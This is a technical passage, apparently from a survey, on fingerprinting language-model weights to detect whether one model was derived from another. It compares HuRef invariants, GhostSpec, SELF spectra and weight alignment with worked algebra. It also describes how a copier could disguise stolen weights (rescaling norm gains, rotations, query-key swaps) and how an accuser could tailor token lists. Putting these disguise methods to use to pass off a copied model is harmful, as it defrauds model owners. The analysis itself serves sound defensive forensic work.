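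Multiplying S_j and A_j by X̂ diag(g) on one side and its transpose on the other cancels the changes to the stream, as in M_a. The examiner need not store the resulting K × K matrices, because the inner product of two models' versions of each matrix reduces to a product of two inner products of vectors of length K. Models with query and key biases, such as Qwen2.5, need additional products in which a bias replaces one or both weight matrices.

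### What summing over heads discards

Summing the heads' products makes the order of the heads irrelevant, but it also hides which columns belong to the same head. The earlier exchange of a coordinate between two heads changed the function but leaves the summed QK product unchanged, because it only moves contributions between the two heads' products.

The loss can be measured by counting the independent ways to change W_Q and W_K without changing an invariant. The table gives these counts for one layer with 32 heads of width 128 and a residual stream of width 4,096, for typical weights.

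| Query-key invariant | Independent changes it misses |
|---|---|
| B₀, summed over heads | 16,777,216 |
| B₀ for each head | 524,288 |
| B_t at every distance, summed over heads | 131,072 |
| B_t at every distance, for each head | 4,096 |

The 4,096 changes in the last row are the actual symmetries of a RoPE layer. W_Q and W_K together have 33.6 million entries, and HuRef's M_a, which uses the product in the first row, does not detect half of the independent changes to them. Nearly all of these undetected changes would ruin the model, so they are of no use to a suspect. But because M_a does not detect them, equal values of M_a are weaker evidence of equivalence than equal values of the finer invariant.

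Separate sums for the queries and keys and for the values and outputs also lose the pairing between each head's QK product and its VO product. To keep this pairing, the examiner can treat each layer as an unordered collection of heads and record S_j, A_j and the VO product for each head. Comparing two models then requires matching their heads, which is unnecessary with the sums.

### Scores of derived and independent models

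Zeng and colleagues compare two models by taking the cosine similarity of their invariant terms (ICS) and multiplying it by 100. They first tested seven base models, from Qwen-7B to Falcon-40B, with two derivatives each. All 14 derivatives scored between 98.98 and 99.99 with their bases. They also compared LLaMA-7B with 13 of its derivatives. The scores ranged from 99.97 for Beaver, which was trained with human feedback, to 82.56 for BiLLa, which had further pretraining in another language.

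Among 28 models that Zeng and colleagues count as independently trained, the average score was 0.38. These models use various vocabularies, so the same row of X̂ often corresponds to different pieces of text in two models. Comparing such models is almost certain to give a low score, so it is an easy test. The higher scores tend to be between models that share a vocabulary. For example, GPT2-Large and Cerebras-GPT-1.3B, which both use GPT-2's vocabulary, score 18.06.

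Four GPT-NeoX models with 350 million parameters each provide a better control. Zeng and colleagues trained them on the same data, in the same order, with the same settings, and changed only the random seed. The models share a vocabulary and everything else that could make independent models alike, and pairs of them scored between 2.08 and 2.40.

The exception among the 28 models is a pair from Meta, OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, with a score of 46.29. They have different widths, so neither can be a plain copy of the other. The high score may come from a component that all the chosen embeddings share. If every row of X̂ is the same vector u plus a small deviation, every entry of M_a is close to the same number, u W_Q W_Kᵀ uᵀ. Two nearly constant matrices have a cosine close to 1 or −1, however different the models are. This could also explain the clearly negative score of −11.07 between Falcon-7B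 and Falcon-180B. The examiner can remove the shared component by subtracting the mean of the chosen embeddings from each one. The mean rotates with the stream, so the terms remain invariant.

Zeng and colleagues also assigned each of 51 derivatives of 18 base models to the base with the highest ICS, and all 51 assignments were correct. The examiner's question is harder because the suspect model may not derive from any of the candidates, so the highest score is evidence of derivation only if it exceeds some threshold.

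### Long further training

An ICS threshold is hard to find once derivatives have been trained much further. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured ICS for several models built from Llama-2-7B. *SELF* reprints their scores, which the table gives on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Derivative of Llama-2-7B | Further training or pruning | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million tokens | 99.5 |
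| WizardMath | 1.8 billion tokens | 99.9 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion tokens | 50.0 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion tokens | 25.5 |
| Llemma | 700 billion tokens | 22.6 |
| Sparse-Llama-2 | single weights set to zero | 94.7 |
| Sheared-Llama-2.7B | pruned to a narrower model, then trained further | 45.8 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B | pruned to a narrower model, then trained further | 35.1 |

Code Llama and Llemma score far above typical unrelated pairs but well below the two OPT models, which score 46.29, so no single threshold can classify all of these pairs correctly.

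For the same two models, the PCS values from Tang and colleagues given earlier are about twice the ICS values. One reason ICS is lower is that each term multiplies four matrices, all of which further training has changed. If the changes are random and each matrix has a cosine of 0.9 with its original, the product has a cosine of roughly 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Multiplying the matrices thus makes the terms invariant but also more sensitive to training.

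In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues confirmed this weakness in Zeng's earlier method. They compared 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, including derivatives with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. A randomly chosen related pair had a higher ICS than a randomly chosen unrelated pair in 95.7 percent of cases. But an examiner who must avoid false accusations needs a strict threshold, which misses more derivatives. On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven families, *SELF* set the threshold so that 1 percent of unrelated pairs exceeded it, and ICS then detected 88.8 percent of the related pairs.

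### Conflicting reports on permutation

Published accounts disagree about whether ICS withstands permutation, the disguise Zeng and colleagues designed it to resist. Zhang and colleagues list permutation among the changes that make ICS ineffective, but Tang and colleagues say ICS uses invariants to resist it, and *SELF* also rates ICS as resistant.

Both sides mean permutations that preserve the function. Zhang and colleagues refer to the reorderings of Fernandez and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues used the permutations described earlier. For any copy permuted in this way, the permutation matrices cancel in all three terms, so ICS must be 100, apart from rounding. A low score can come only from how a tester applied the permutation or computed the terms.

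The easiest mistake is to combine permuted weights with the original embeddings. The term is then X̂ PᵀW_Q W_KᵀP X̂ᵀ, and P does not cancel. In the small example, swapping the two stream coordinates turns the QK product into the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). The entry of M_a is still 7 with the swapped embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 3), but it is 17 with the original embeddings. In a wide model, this mistake would make a perfect copy look about as similar to the original as an unrelated model does.

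This can happen because a program loads the embeddings from the original model's file, or because the tester permuted the layers but forgot the embedding matrix. In the second case, the permuted model no longer works, so comparing its logits with the original's would reveal the error.

Other scores from Zhang and colleagues also suggest a problem with how they computed the rival methods. They give WizardMath an ICS of 0.9994 but a PCS of only 0.025, although a model that has barely changed should score high on both. Their PCS for Code Llama is 0.0105, where Tang and colleagues found 0.53. The likely cause is that WizardMath and Code Llama have larger vocabularies than Llama-2-7B. If a program flattens all the weights into one vector, every extra row of the embedding matrix shifts all the numbers after it. Vicuna-1.5, whose vocabulary is the same size as Llama-2-7B's, has a PCS of 0.9985 in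 the same comparison.

The algebra therefore shows that Tang and colleagues are right. Anyone who repeats the test should first check that the permuted model gives the same logits as the original, then take the embeddings and the weights from the same file.

### Choosing tokens to support a false claim

The terms depend on the choice of tokens as well as the weights, so a dishonest accuser could pick tokens that make unrelated models look alike. *SELF* demonstrates this on Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with random lists of tokens, keeps those that make the two models look most alike, and produces new lists by recombining them and replacing some tokens. After 100 generations, the similarity had risen from 28 to 95 percent without any change to either model's weights.

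These percentages are not ICS values. HuRef also serves owners who keep their weights secret. They cannot publish the terms because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, the rank of the terms alone can reveal the width of the stream. A small neural network therefore compresses the six matrices into 512 numbers, which an image generator turns into a picture of a dog. Related models should produce similar pictures. The attack made the two lists of 512 numbers similar, and the pictures became similar too.

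Six matrices of size 4,096 × 4,096 have about 100 million entries, so the compressed version discards nearly all the differences between two models. Even before the attack, the two unrelated models had a similarity of 28 percent, while the average ICS of unrelated models is below 1. Making all 100 million entries agree should be much harder than making 512 numbers agree. *SELF* does not test whether a search over tokens can make all the entries agree.

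However, an accuser who could choose X̂ freely would not need a search. If X̂ contains the same token 4,096 times, every entry of M_a is the same number. Any two models then have a cosine of exactly 1 or −1 for this term, unless that number is zero. A very short list is almost as easy to abuse. With a single token, the six matrices shrink to six numbers, and some of the tens of thousands of possible tokens will make these numbers nearly align in both models.

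HuRef's rule excludes such lists because it requires the least frequent tokens of a standard corpus. But Zeng and colleagues' instructions let users supply their own sorted token list, and their cryptographic proof does not check whether the tokens follow the rule. The proof shows that the owner computed the fingerprint correctly from some committed set of embeddings. An accuser could also try many corpora and report only the one with the highest score.

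Fixing the tokens in advance answers this objection, because a list chosen without reference to the suspect model cannot be tailored to it. Before anyone compares the two models, the parties would have to agree on the corpus, the number of tokens, the layers, and how to order tokens that occur equally often.

A suspect who knows a public list can overwrite the embeddings of its tokens with little harm to the model, because the tokens are rare. Drawing the tokens at random from the shared vocabulary, after both parties have handed over their weights, prevents both kinds of manipulation. The examiner can repeat the draw many times and report the range of scores. For a true copy, every draw gives 100, whereas a score produced by coincidence or a tailored list would stand out from the rest.

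## Spectra of weight products and learned invariant functions

HuRef's terms need the embeddings of chosen tokens to cancel a rotation of the residual stream. An examiner can avoid choosing tokens by computing each weight product's spectrum, which a rotation cannot change. The spectrum of a square matrix can mean either its singular values or its eigenvalues.

### Singular values

A d × d matrix M sends a row vector x to xM and maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d of M are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Rotating the sphere before applying M gives the same sphere, and rotating the ellipsoid afterwards does not change the lengths of its axes, so multiplying M by a rotation on either side leaves the singular values unchanged.

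The algebra uses the singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ, which exists for every matrix. U and V are orthogonal, and Σ is diagonal with the singular values as its entries. Let M be the QK product of a model whose norm gains are all 1. In a copy with stream rotation Q and new head coordinates C, the C cancels in the product, which leaves

QᵀMQ = (QᵀU) Σ (QᵀV)ᵀ.

Since QᵀU and QᵀV are orthogonal, this is a singular value decomposition with the same Σ. The VO product W_V W_O becomes Qᵀ W_V W_O Q, so its singular values are also unchanged.

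For a 2 × 2 matrix, the squares of the two singular values have the same sum as the squares of the entries, and the product of the singular values is the absolute value of the determinant. The QK product used earlier, with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), has squared entries that add up to 6 and a determinant of 1, so its singular values are 2.414 and 0.414. After the rotation, the rows were (0.04, 0.72) and (−1.28, 1.96). The squared entries still add up to 6 and the determinant is still 1, so the singular values are the same, although every entry has changed.

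The proof applies to the product but not to its factors, because the singular values of W_Q alone change when W_Q becomes W_Q C, unless C is a rotation.

### Eigenvalues

A number λ is an eigenvalue of a square matrix N if xN = λx for some vector x other than zero, which means that N only stretches x and does not turn it. Eigenvalues can be complex. They survive a similarity transformation, which replaces N with S⁻¹NS for an invertible S, because xN = λx implies

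(xS)(S⁻¹NS) = xNS = λ(xS).

The matrix W_QᵀW_K undergoes such a transformation when somebody disguises a head. With W_Q′ = QᵀW_Q C and W_K′ = QᵀW_K C⁻ᵀ,

W_Q′ᵀW_K′ = CᵀW_Qᵀ QQᵀ W_K C⁻ᵀ = Cᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) C⁻ᵀ.

The rotation cancels in the middle, and the change of head coordinates remains as a similarity transformation with S = C⁻ᵀ.

In an example head without RoPE, W_Q has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and W_K has the rows (3, 1) and (−1, 1), so W_QᵀW_K has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 2). The eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here 5, and multiply to its determinant, here 4, so they are 4 and 1. If a suspect doubles the second query coordinate and halves the second key coordinate, W_QᵀW_K becomes the matrix with the rows (3, 0.5) and (4, 2). Its diagonal sum and determinant are still 5 and 4, so its eigenvalues are unchanged. Its singular values change from 4.13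 and 0.97 to 5.36 and 0.75, so an examiner has to use the eigenvalues.

W_QᵀW_K and the QK product W_Q W_Kᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, because AB and BA share their nonzero eigenvalues whenever both products exist, and transposing a matrix does not change its eigenvalues. The QK product therefore determines both spectra. In the example, the QK product has rows (4, 0) and (1, 1), and its eigenvalues are again 4 and 1.

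Singular values and eigenvalues react differently to further training. By Weyl's inequality, adding a matrix Δ to M moves no singular value by more than the largest singular value of Δ. Eigenvalues can move further. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has two eigenvalues of 0, and changing its lower left entry to 0.0001 turns them into 0.01 and −0.01. For Llama-2-7B, *SELF* gives the factor by which a small change to the matrix can be magnified in an eigenvalue. This factor averages between 21 and 35 for the 256 largest eigenvalues in each of the first eight layers, but for one eigenvalue it is 931. Even so, the eigenvalues in Code Llama had moved less in total than the singular values in all eight layers.

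### Norm gains change both lists

The proofs assume that the matrices in the model file are the ones that multiply the normalised stream. With norm gains, a suspect can divide the gains by some factors and multiply the rows of W_Q, W_K and W_V by the same factors. If D is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the stored products become

W_Q W_Kᵀ → D W_Q W_Kᵀ D and W_QᵀW_K → W_QᵀD²W_K.

The first change is a rotation, and the second a similarity transformation, only if every factor is 1 or −1. Suppose the suspect halves the second gain in the first example and doubles the second row of W_Q and of W_K. The QK product then has rows (1, 4) and (0, 4). Its singular values change from 2.414 and 0.414 to 5.70 and 0.70, and its eigenvalues change from 1 and 1 to 1 and 4. Dividing each list by its largest value does not undo this, because the ratios within each list have changed.

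Sign flips are harmless here, although they can ruin HuRef's published terms. If every factor is 1 or −1, D is orthogonal and D² is the identity.

A full rotation of a model with unequal gains also changes the stored products, because the suspect has to fold the old gains into the weights before rotating. The examiner must therefore fold the gains of both models and compute the singular values of

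diag(g) W_Q W_Kᵀ diag(g) and diag(g) W_V W_O,

and the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ diag(g)² W_K. For LayerNorm models, mean subtraction has to go into these matrices as well. The formulas of Wang and colleagues and of *SELF* contain no gains. *SELF* leaves the norm layers out because they hold too few parameters to make a fingerprint, but a few thousand gains can alter the spectrum of every matrix that follows them.

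### GhostSpec

Wang and colleagues compute the singular values of the QK product and the VO product in every layer. They expect the large ones to last, citing work by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, who found that fine-tuning mostly affects directions with small singular values. GhostSpec therefore discards the small ones. It decides how many to keep with the effective rank. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives fractions p₁, p₂, …, and the effective rank is

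exp(−Σ p_j log p_j).

Four equal singular values have an effective rank of 4, a single nonzero value has an effective rank of 1, and the values 2.414 and 0.414 have an effective rank of 1.52. To compare two layers, GhostSpec cuts both lists of singular values to the smaller of their two effective ranks. It then linearly rescales each list so that its largest value is 1 and its smallest is 0, and computes the mean squared difference between the lists. The distance between the layers is the average of this difference over the two products.

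Models can differ in depth, so GhostSpec also has to decide which layers to compare. It matches every layer of the shallower model to a layer of the deeper one, keeping the order, and may skip layers of the deeper model at a cost of 0.002 for each layer skipped between two matches. An algorithm called POSA finds the cheapest matching by dynamic programming, which builds the best matching for the first layers and extends it one layer at a time. The distance between the models, δ, is the average over the matched layers. GhostSpec converts it into

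score = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−1000(δ − 0.00371))).

Even two identical models, for which δ = 0, score only 0.976. Wang and colleagues call two models related if they score above 0.85, which corresponds to a distance below about 0.0020.

Both disguised copies of Llama-2-7B scored 0.976. Permutation could not have affected the first copy's score, because Wang and colleagues permuted only feed-forward neurons and GhostSpec uses only attention matrices. The second copy, with rotated and rescaled attention matrices, does test the algebra. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues disguised Llama-2-7B-chat. Comparing the singular values of the four attention matrices directly gave a score of 0.259, whereas comparing those of the matrix products gave 0.976. None of these copies had a permuted or rotated residual stream, or gains moved into the weights.

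The highest reported score for an unrelated model is 0.50, for OPT-6.7B against Llama-2-7B. This score corresponds to a distance of 0.0037, nearly twice the limit, so it does not mean that the models are half related. Sheared-Llama-1.3B, which derives from Llama-2-7B, scored 0.889, a distance of 0.0016. The gap between true derivatives and unrelated models is therefore narrower than the scores of the disguised copies suggest.

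Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on their 55 pairs. It gave an F1 score, which combines missed derivatives and false alarms, of 0.987 out of 1. That score alone would be optimistic because they chose the threshold on the same pairs, but they also applied the same threshold to 12 pairs with new base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, and classified all of them correctly. A second version of GhostSpec averages the normalised singular values in each layer and correlates the resulting sequences. It also classified all 12 pairs correctly, though the unrelated MiniMA-3B scored 0.6097, just below the threshold of 0.61.

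Using both products separates related from unrelated models better than using either alone. On 28 pairs, the average scores of the two groups differed by 0.71 with the QK product, 0.57 with the VO product and 0.74 with both. Extracting the singular values of an 8-billion-parameter model took 132 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and comparing two models took less than a second.

Wang and colleagues also compared the singular values of the feed-forward up- and down-projections, taken separately, and found scores above 0.96 for fine-tuned models and near zero for unrelated ones. Reordering the neurons does not change these singular values, but a suspect can change them by moving scaling factors between the two matrices. In a SwiGLU model, this rescaling would not change the singular values of the product W₁W₂.

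### SELF

*SELF* uses both the singular values and the eigenvalues of the QK product and leaves out the value and output matrices. From each of the first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the 256 eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K with the largest magnitude. The matrices contain all heads of a layer, since a single head of width 128 would have only 128 eigenvalues. Scaling each list to unit Euclidean norm removes any common factor. The resulting fingerprint has 4,096 numbers regardless of model size, and the distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their fingerprints. *SELF* treats two models as related if this distance is below 24.

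Two experiments on OPT-1.3B test whether the fingerprint stays nearly the same when the weights are disguised. The first is the reordering of the residual stream mentioned earlier, which barely changed the logits. It changed the entries of the query matrices by 2.7 million in total, but the fingerprint by only 0.0049. The second multiplied the queries of each head by a random invertible matrix C and the keys by its inverse transpose. OPT has no RoPE, so any invertible C is allowed. With the first eight layers disguised this way, the fingerprint changed by 0.0259 and no output logit changed by more than 0.000255. Both results agree with the proofs, but neither experiment included a rotation of the stream or factors moved out of the gains.

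A pruning experiment on Llama-2-7B comes closer to testing rotation. It used SliceGPT, the method of Ashkboos and colleagues, which folds the gains and rotates the stream before deleting coordinates. The distance to the original stayed below 24 even after a quarter of the model was removed and perplexity on one benchmark rose above 60, a level the paper describes as unacceptable. Ordinary gains therefore do not seem to raise a rotated copy's distance above the threshold. A suspect who chooses the factors deliberately can change the stored spectra much more.

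The table compares the two methods on models that both of them tested against Llama-2-7B.

| Model | GhostSpec score (related above 0.85) | SELF distance (related below 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5, fine-tuned | 0.976 | 0.9 |
| Llemma, 700 billion further tokens | 0.953 | 12.7 |
| Sheared-Llama-2.7B, pruned and trained further | 0.905 | 9.8 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B, pruned and trained further | 0.889 | 16.8 |
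| OPT-6.7B, unrelated | 0.503 | 108.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated | 0.000 | 57.4 |

GhostSpec and *SELF* both identify Llemma as related to Llama-2-7B, although its ICS was only 22.6. They disagree about which unrelated models are most similar to Llama-2-7B. GhostSpec comes close to classifying OPT-6.7B as related, whereas *SELF* places it furthest from Llama-2-7B among the ten unrelated models and Mistral-7B closest, at 34.5. Because of this disagreement, an examiner who runs both methods is less likely to accuse a developer wrongly.

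*SELF* compared a set of derived models with their bases one by one, and the largest distance was 23.3, for a version of Sheared-Llama-1.3B that had no training after pruning. The threshold of 24 is just above this distance and well below that of the closest unrelated model. On LeafBench, a larger test, this threshold classified 99.6 percent of pairs correctly, and any threshold from 22 to 26 classified more than 99 percent correctly. The errors mainly involved dot-v2.7, a merged model that contains so little of TinyLlama that its distance exceeded 24. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of unrelated pairs were wrongly classified as related, *SELF* detected 97.9 percent of related pairs, compared with 88.8 percent for ICS.

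How well the comparison separates related from unrelated models depends strongly on the choice of matrices. In the one-by-one comparisons, which exclude LeafBench, the closest unrelated pair was 11.3 further apart than the most distant related pair with the query and key matrices. With the value and output matrices, the two groups overlapped by 8.1. Adding the VO product improves GhostSpec, but this does not contradict the earlier finding because GhostSpec uses all layers, not just the first eight, and normalises the lists differently.

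*SELF* also describes fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to change its fingerprint on purpose. When the training aimed only to move the model away from the original, the distance stayed below 17 even after the model had become much worse. When it aimed to imitate Qwen2.5-7B, the model ended up 6.1 from its own original and 52.7 from Qwen2.5-7B, with a perplexity as high as 4,071 on one benchmark. Wang and colleagues tried something similar with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and also report that its spectrum was hard to change without harming its abilities. These attacks rely on training, whereas moving factors out of the gains changes the stored spectra without harming the model.

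### Directions of singular vectors

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) combines the singular values and singular vectors of the weight matrices themselves, not of their products, to determine whether and how two models are related. It distinguishes independent models, models of different sizes from one series, and models with a common base.

The first measure, Trace, takes the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values, which equals the Euclidean length of the flattened matrix. This gives one number per layer for each of the seven kinds of matrix in a gated transformer. For each kind, Trace correlates the two models' sequences of numbers, stretching the shorter one if the depths differ, and then averages the seven correlations. Independent models scored 0.31 on average, models from one series 0.65, and models with a common base at least 0.997. The figure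 for models from one series is unreliable, because adding small random noise to the weights lowered the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from 0.617 to 0.029, although it left most scores almost unchanged.

The second measure, subspace alignment, compares directions. For each matrix W = UΣVᵀ, it uses the subspace spanned by the 256 columns of U with the largest singular values. If U_A and U_B hold these columns for two models, the singular values of U_AᵀU_B are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Chen and colleagues average the three smallest cosines, so the score reflects the directions that have moved most. They then average over the three lowest-scoring layers and over the kinds of matrix. The score falls with more fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 against a version trained on a tenth of an instruction data set and 0.889 against one trained on all of it.

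Chen and colleagues tested quantised, pruned, merged and distilled models, but no permuted or rotated ones. Rotating the stream turns a matrix W that reads from it into QᵀW = (QᵀU)ΣVᵀ, so the examiner compares U with QᵀU. If the rotation is random and the stream has width 4,096, the smallest cosines between two 256-dimensional subspaces are close to zero, so a perfect copy looks unrelated. If a program stores the matrices transposed, U and V exchange roles. A rotation of the stream then affects the matrices that write to it, and changes inside heads and feed-forward layers affect the matrices that read from it. A suspect who makes all these changes can disguise the directions in all seven kinds of matrix.

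Rotation does not change Trace if the gains are folded, because rotating a matrix preserves its norm. But rescaling does change it, so a suspect can give the query sequence any shape by multiplying each layer's query matrices by a positive number chosen for that layer and dividing the key matrices by the same number.

Directions are still useful if the examiner first compares them within one model. For two layers of the same model, a rotation Q turns U₁ᵀU₂ into (QᵀU₁)ᵀ(QᵀU₂), which equals U₁ᵀU₂, so the angles between the layers' directions are the same in every rotated copy. Taking the directions from the folded QK and VO products keeps changes inside the heads from affecting them.

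### Different matrices with the same spectrum

A spectrum is an incomplete invariant, because different matrices can share it. For example, the matrices with rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and rows (0, 2), (1, 0) both have singular values 2 and 1. If they are used as QK products, a token with embedding (1, 0) attends to itself with a score of 2 under the first matrix and 0 under the second.

These two matrices have different eigenvalues, 2 and 1 for the first and √2 and −√2 for the second. But different matrices can also share both their singular values and their eigenvalues. Swapping the query and key matrices of a layer transposes the QK product, and a matrix has the same singular values and eigenvalues as its transpose. After the swap, token b's score for token a is what a's score for b was before. Swapping them in every layer of Llama-2-7B would wreck the model, yet its distance to the original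 in *SELF* would be zero. That paper's claim that singular values and eigenvalues guarantee a unique fingerprint is therefore wrong.

A spectrum captures only a small part of a weight product. In Llama-2-7B, a layer's QK product has about 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. The remaining dimensions correspond to rotating the two sides of the product independently, and separately in each layer, whereas a real symmetry must use the same rotation on both sides and in all layers.

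This matters little for exact copies unless somebody has forged a match, because thousands of numbers would not agree almost exactly by accident. A disguised copy of OPT-1.3B was within 0.03 of its original, while none of the ten unrelated models in *SELF* came within 34 of Llama-2-7B.

The objection has more force when a model has had much further training, because the examiner then accepts rough agreement, which can also arise when developers use similar methods. Chen and colleagues observed that the singular values of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, two models of different widths, decline in nearly the same way. The hardest test would be a set of models that differ only in their random seed, like the four that Zeng and colleagues trained. The ten unrelated models in *SELF* differ in much more than their seeds, so their large distances do not show how often independent models with a common recipe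 would match.

Wang and colleagues compared Pangu-Pro-MoE, whose origin was under debate, with other models. Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of it were the most similar to Pangu-Pro-MoE. They call this a potential connection that needs further evidence.

An examiner can recover some of the missing information from products across layers. If M₁ and M₂ are the folded QK products of two layers, a rotation turns M₁M₂ into

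QᵀM₁Q · QᵀM₂Q = Qᵀ M₁M₂ Q,

so the singular values of M₁M₂ are also invariant. They depend on how the two layers are oriented relative to each other. For example, let M₁ be diag(2, 1). Whether M₂ is diag(2, 1) or diag(1, 2), each layer has the singular values 2 and 1. The product is diag(4, 1) in the first case and diag(2, 2) in the second, so its singular values differ. A forger who matches every layer separately would still fail this comparison.

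### Networks that take weights as input

The invariants so far come from formulas that somebody derived by hand. Another approach is to train a neural network that takes the weights of other networks as its input, and to build it so that its output cannot change under chosen symmetries. The simplest construction applies one trained function φ to each neuron's incoming weights u_j and outgoing weights w_j and adds up the results:

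Σ_j φ(u_j, w_j).

This sum does not depend on the order of the neurons for any learned φ. Such networks usually have several equivariant layers, where reordering the input neurons reorders the layer's output in the same way. These are followed by an invariant layer, whose output does not depend on the order.

Too much invariance is also a problem. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) gives the example of ordinary attention over a network's individual weights. It is equivariant to every permutation of the weights, including false symmetries that change what the network computes, such as moving a weight to another layer. The paper's own layer lets the rows and columns of adjacent weight matrices attend to each other, and uses a learned code for each layer. The paper proves that this layer is equivariant to reordering neurons and to no other permutation of the weights. It handles fully connected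 and convolutional networks, but not attention heads.

Tran and colleagues designed Transformer-NFN for transformers. Reordering the heads or the neurons, or applying invertible matrices C and N inside a head, does not change its output. Its invariant layer contains the QK and VO products, each summed over the heads, as in HuRef. This layer therefore cannot distinguish which columns belong to the same head unless the equivariant layers before it have preserved that information.

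Transformer-NFN would nevertheless be unsuitable for an examiner. It gives each entry of the QK product its own coefficient, so permuting the residual stream changes its output. Its output also fails to change when the coordinates between attention and the feed-forward layer are reordered in that one place only, which would break an ordinary transformer. It has this invariance because the blocks that Tran and colleagues consider have no residual additions, so those coordinates can have any order.

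The Universal Weight Encoder of Kozyra and Bronstein covers permutations of the stream. A program traces a model's code, finds which weight-matrix axes must be permuted together, and builds a graph from them. The encoder leaves out all continuous changes, including C, N and rotations, and the program rejects models with rotary embeddings, including Llama and Qwen.

| Network | Changes that leave its output the same | Changes it does not cover |
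|---|---|---|
| Neural Functional Transformer | neuron order | neuron rescaling, all changes in attention |
| Transformer-NFN | order of heads and neurons, C and N | permutation and rotation of the stream, factors moved between gains and weights, rescaled ReLU neurons |
| Universal Weight Encoder | order of heads, neurons, stream coordinates and coordinates inside heads | C and N in general, rotation of the stream, all rescaling |

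The published tests of these three networks cover tasks other than lineage. *Neural Functional Transformers* classifies images from the weights of small networks that encode them, edits such weights, and predicts how well networks generalise. Tran and colleagues predicted the accuracy of small transformers drawn from a collection of more than 125,000. The rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was 0.905 for digit recognition and 0.910 for news topics, compared with 0.881 and 0.879 for the best competing methods. Kozyra and Bronstein predicted the losses of 1,200 image classifiers with 100 different architectures. For architectures absent from the encoder's training data, the rank correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the best competitor.

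Good results on these tasks do not imply good results on lineage. Two independently trained models can have the same accuracy, so a network trained to predict accuracy learns to give them similar outputs. Detecting lineage would require training the network to give similar outputs for a model and its fine-tuned versions, and different outputs for models that differ only in their random seed.

Size is also an obstacle. The version of Transformer-NFN that Kozyra and Bronstein trained for their comparison has 1.18 billion parameters, although the classifiers it processes have at most about 2 million. Their own encoder is much smaller and completed training steps on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, but they have not measured how well it predicts at that scale.

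It is easier to give an ordinary network inputs that are already invariant. HuRef's encoder, which Zeng and colleagues built to identify base models, takes the invariant terms as input. Its output is invariant to exactly the changes that those terms cancel, so the correction for norm gains has to come before the encoder. The same holds for a network that takes singular values as input, and training cannot restore information that the spectra omit.

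## Aligning two models before comparing them

Weight products and spectra cancel a disguising transformation without requiring the examiner to identify it. The examiner can instead estimate the transformation the suspect applied, undo it, and compare the two sets of weights directly. After a successful alignment, both models are in the same coordinates, so PCS works again and the examiner can see which matrices further training has changed. But a search for the best-fitting transformation finds some resemblance between any two models, even unrelated ones.

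### Finding a permutation

Suppose a suspect makes model B by copying model A, reordering the coordinates of the residual stream and flipping some of their signs. Each column of model A's embedding matrix then appears somewhere in model B's, either unchanged or negated. To match the columns, the examiner computes the cosine between every column of A and every column of B, then solves a linear assignment problem to find the one-to-one pairing with the largest sum of absolute cosines.

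| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the examiner takes the largest entry first, A1 is paired with B1. A3 then goes with B3, which leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.5. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.0, the highest total of the six possible pairings. The cosine of A1 and B2 is negative, so the examiner concludes that the suspect flipped the sign of that coordinate.

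A stream of width 4,096 has 4,096! possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows only with the cube of the width. In an exact copy, each row of the table has one entry of 1 or −1, which identifies the pair. The algorithm is useful when further training has made the matches less clear.

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs feed-forward neurons in the same way. For each pair of neurons, one from each model, it adds the inner products of their incoming weights, their biases and their outgoing weights. This works only if both residual streams use the same coordinates, so an examiner has to align the streams first. In a SwiGLU layer, pairing by the gate columns is safest because a suspect cannot rescale them.

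### Finding a rotation

Let X and Y be n × d matrices that hold the embeddings of the same n tokens in models A and B. Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix Q that brings XQ closest to Y. Since Q preserves length, the squared distance is

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. With the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, the trace equals tr(VᵀQᵀU Σ). The matrix VᵀQᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace cannot exceed the sum of the singular values. It reaches this sum when VᵀQᵀU is the identity, which gives the solution

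Q = UVᵀ.

The cosine between XQ and Y is then the sum of the singular values of XᵀY divided by ‖X‖‖Y‖.

In an earlier example, a rotation turned the embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 1) into (−1, 2) and (1, 3). For these embeddings, XᵀY has the rows (2, 11) and (−1, 7). If Q has the rows (c, u) and (−u, c), the trace is 9c + 12u. When c² + u² = 1, the trace is largest at c = 0.6 and u = 0.8, which is the rotation that produced the copy. The trace is then 15, and ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are also 15, so the cosine is 1.

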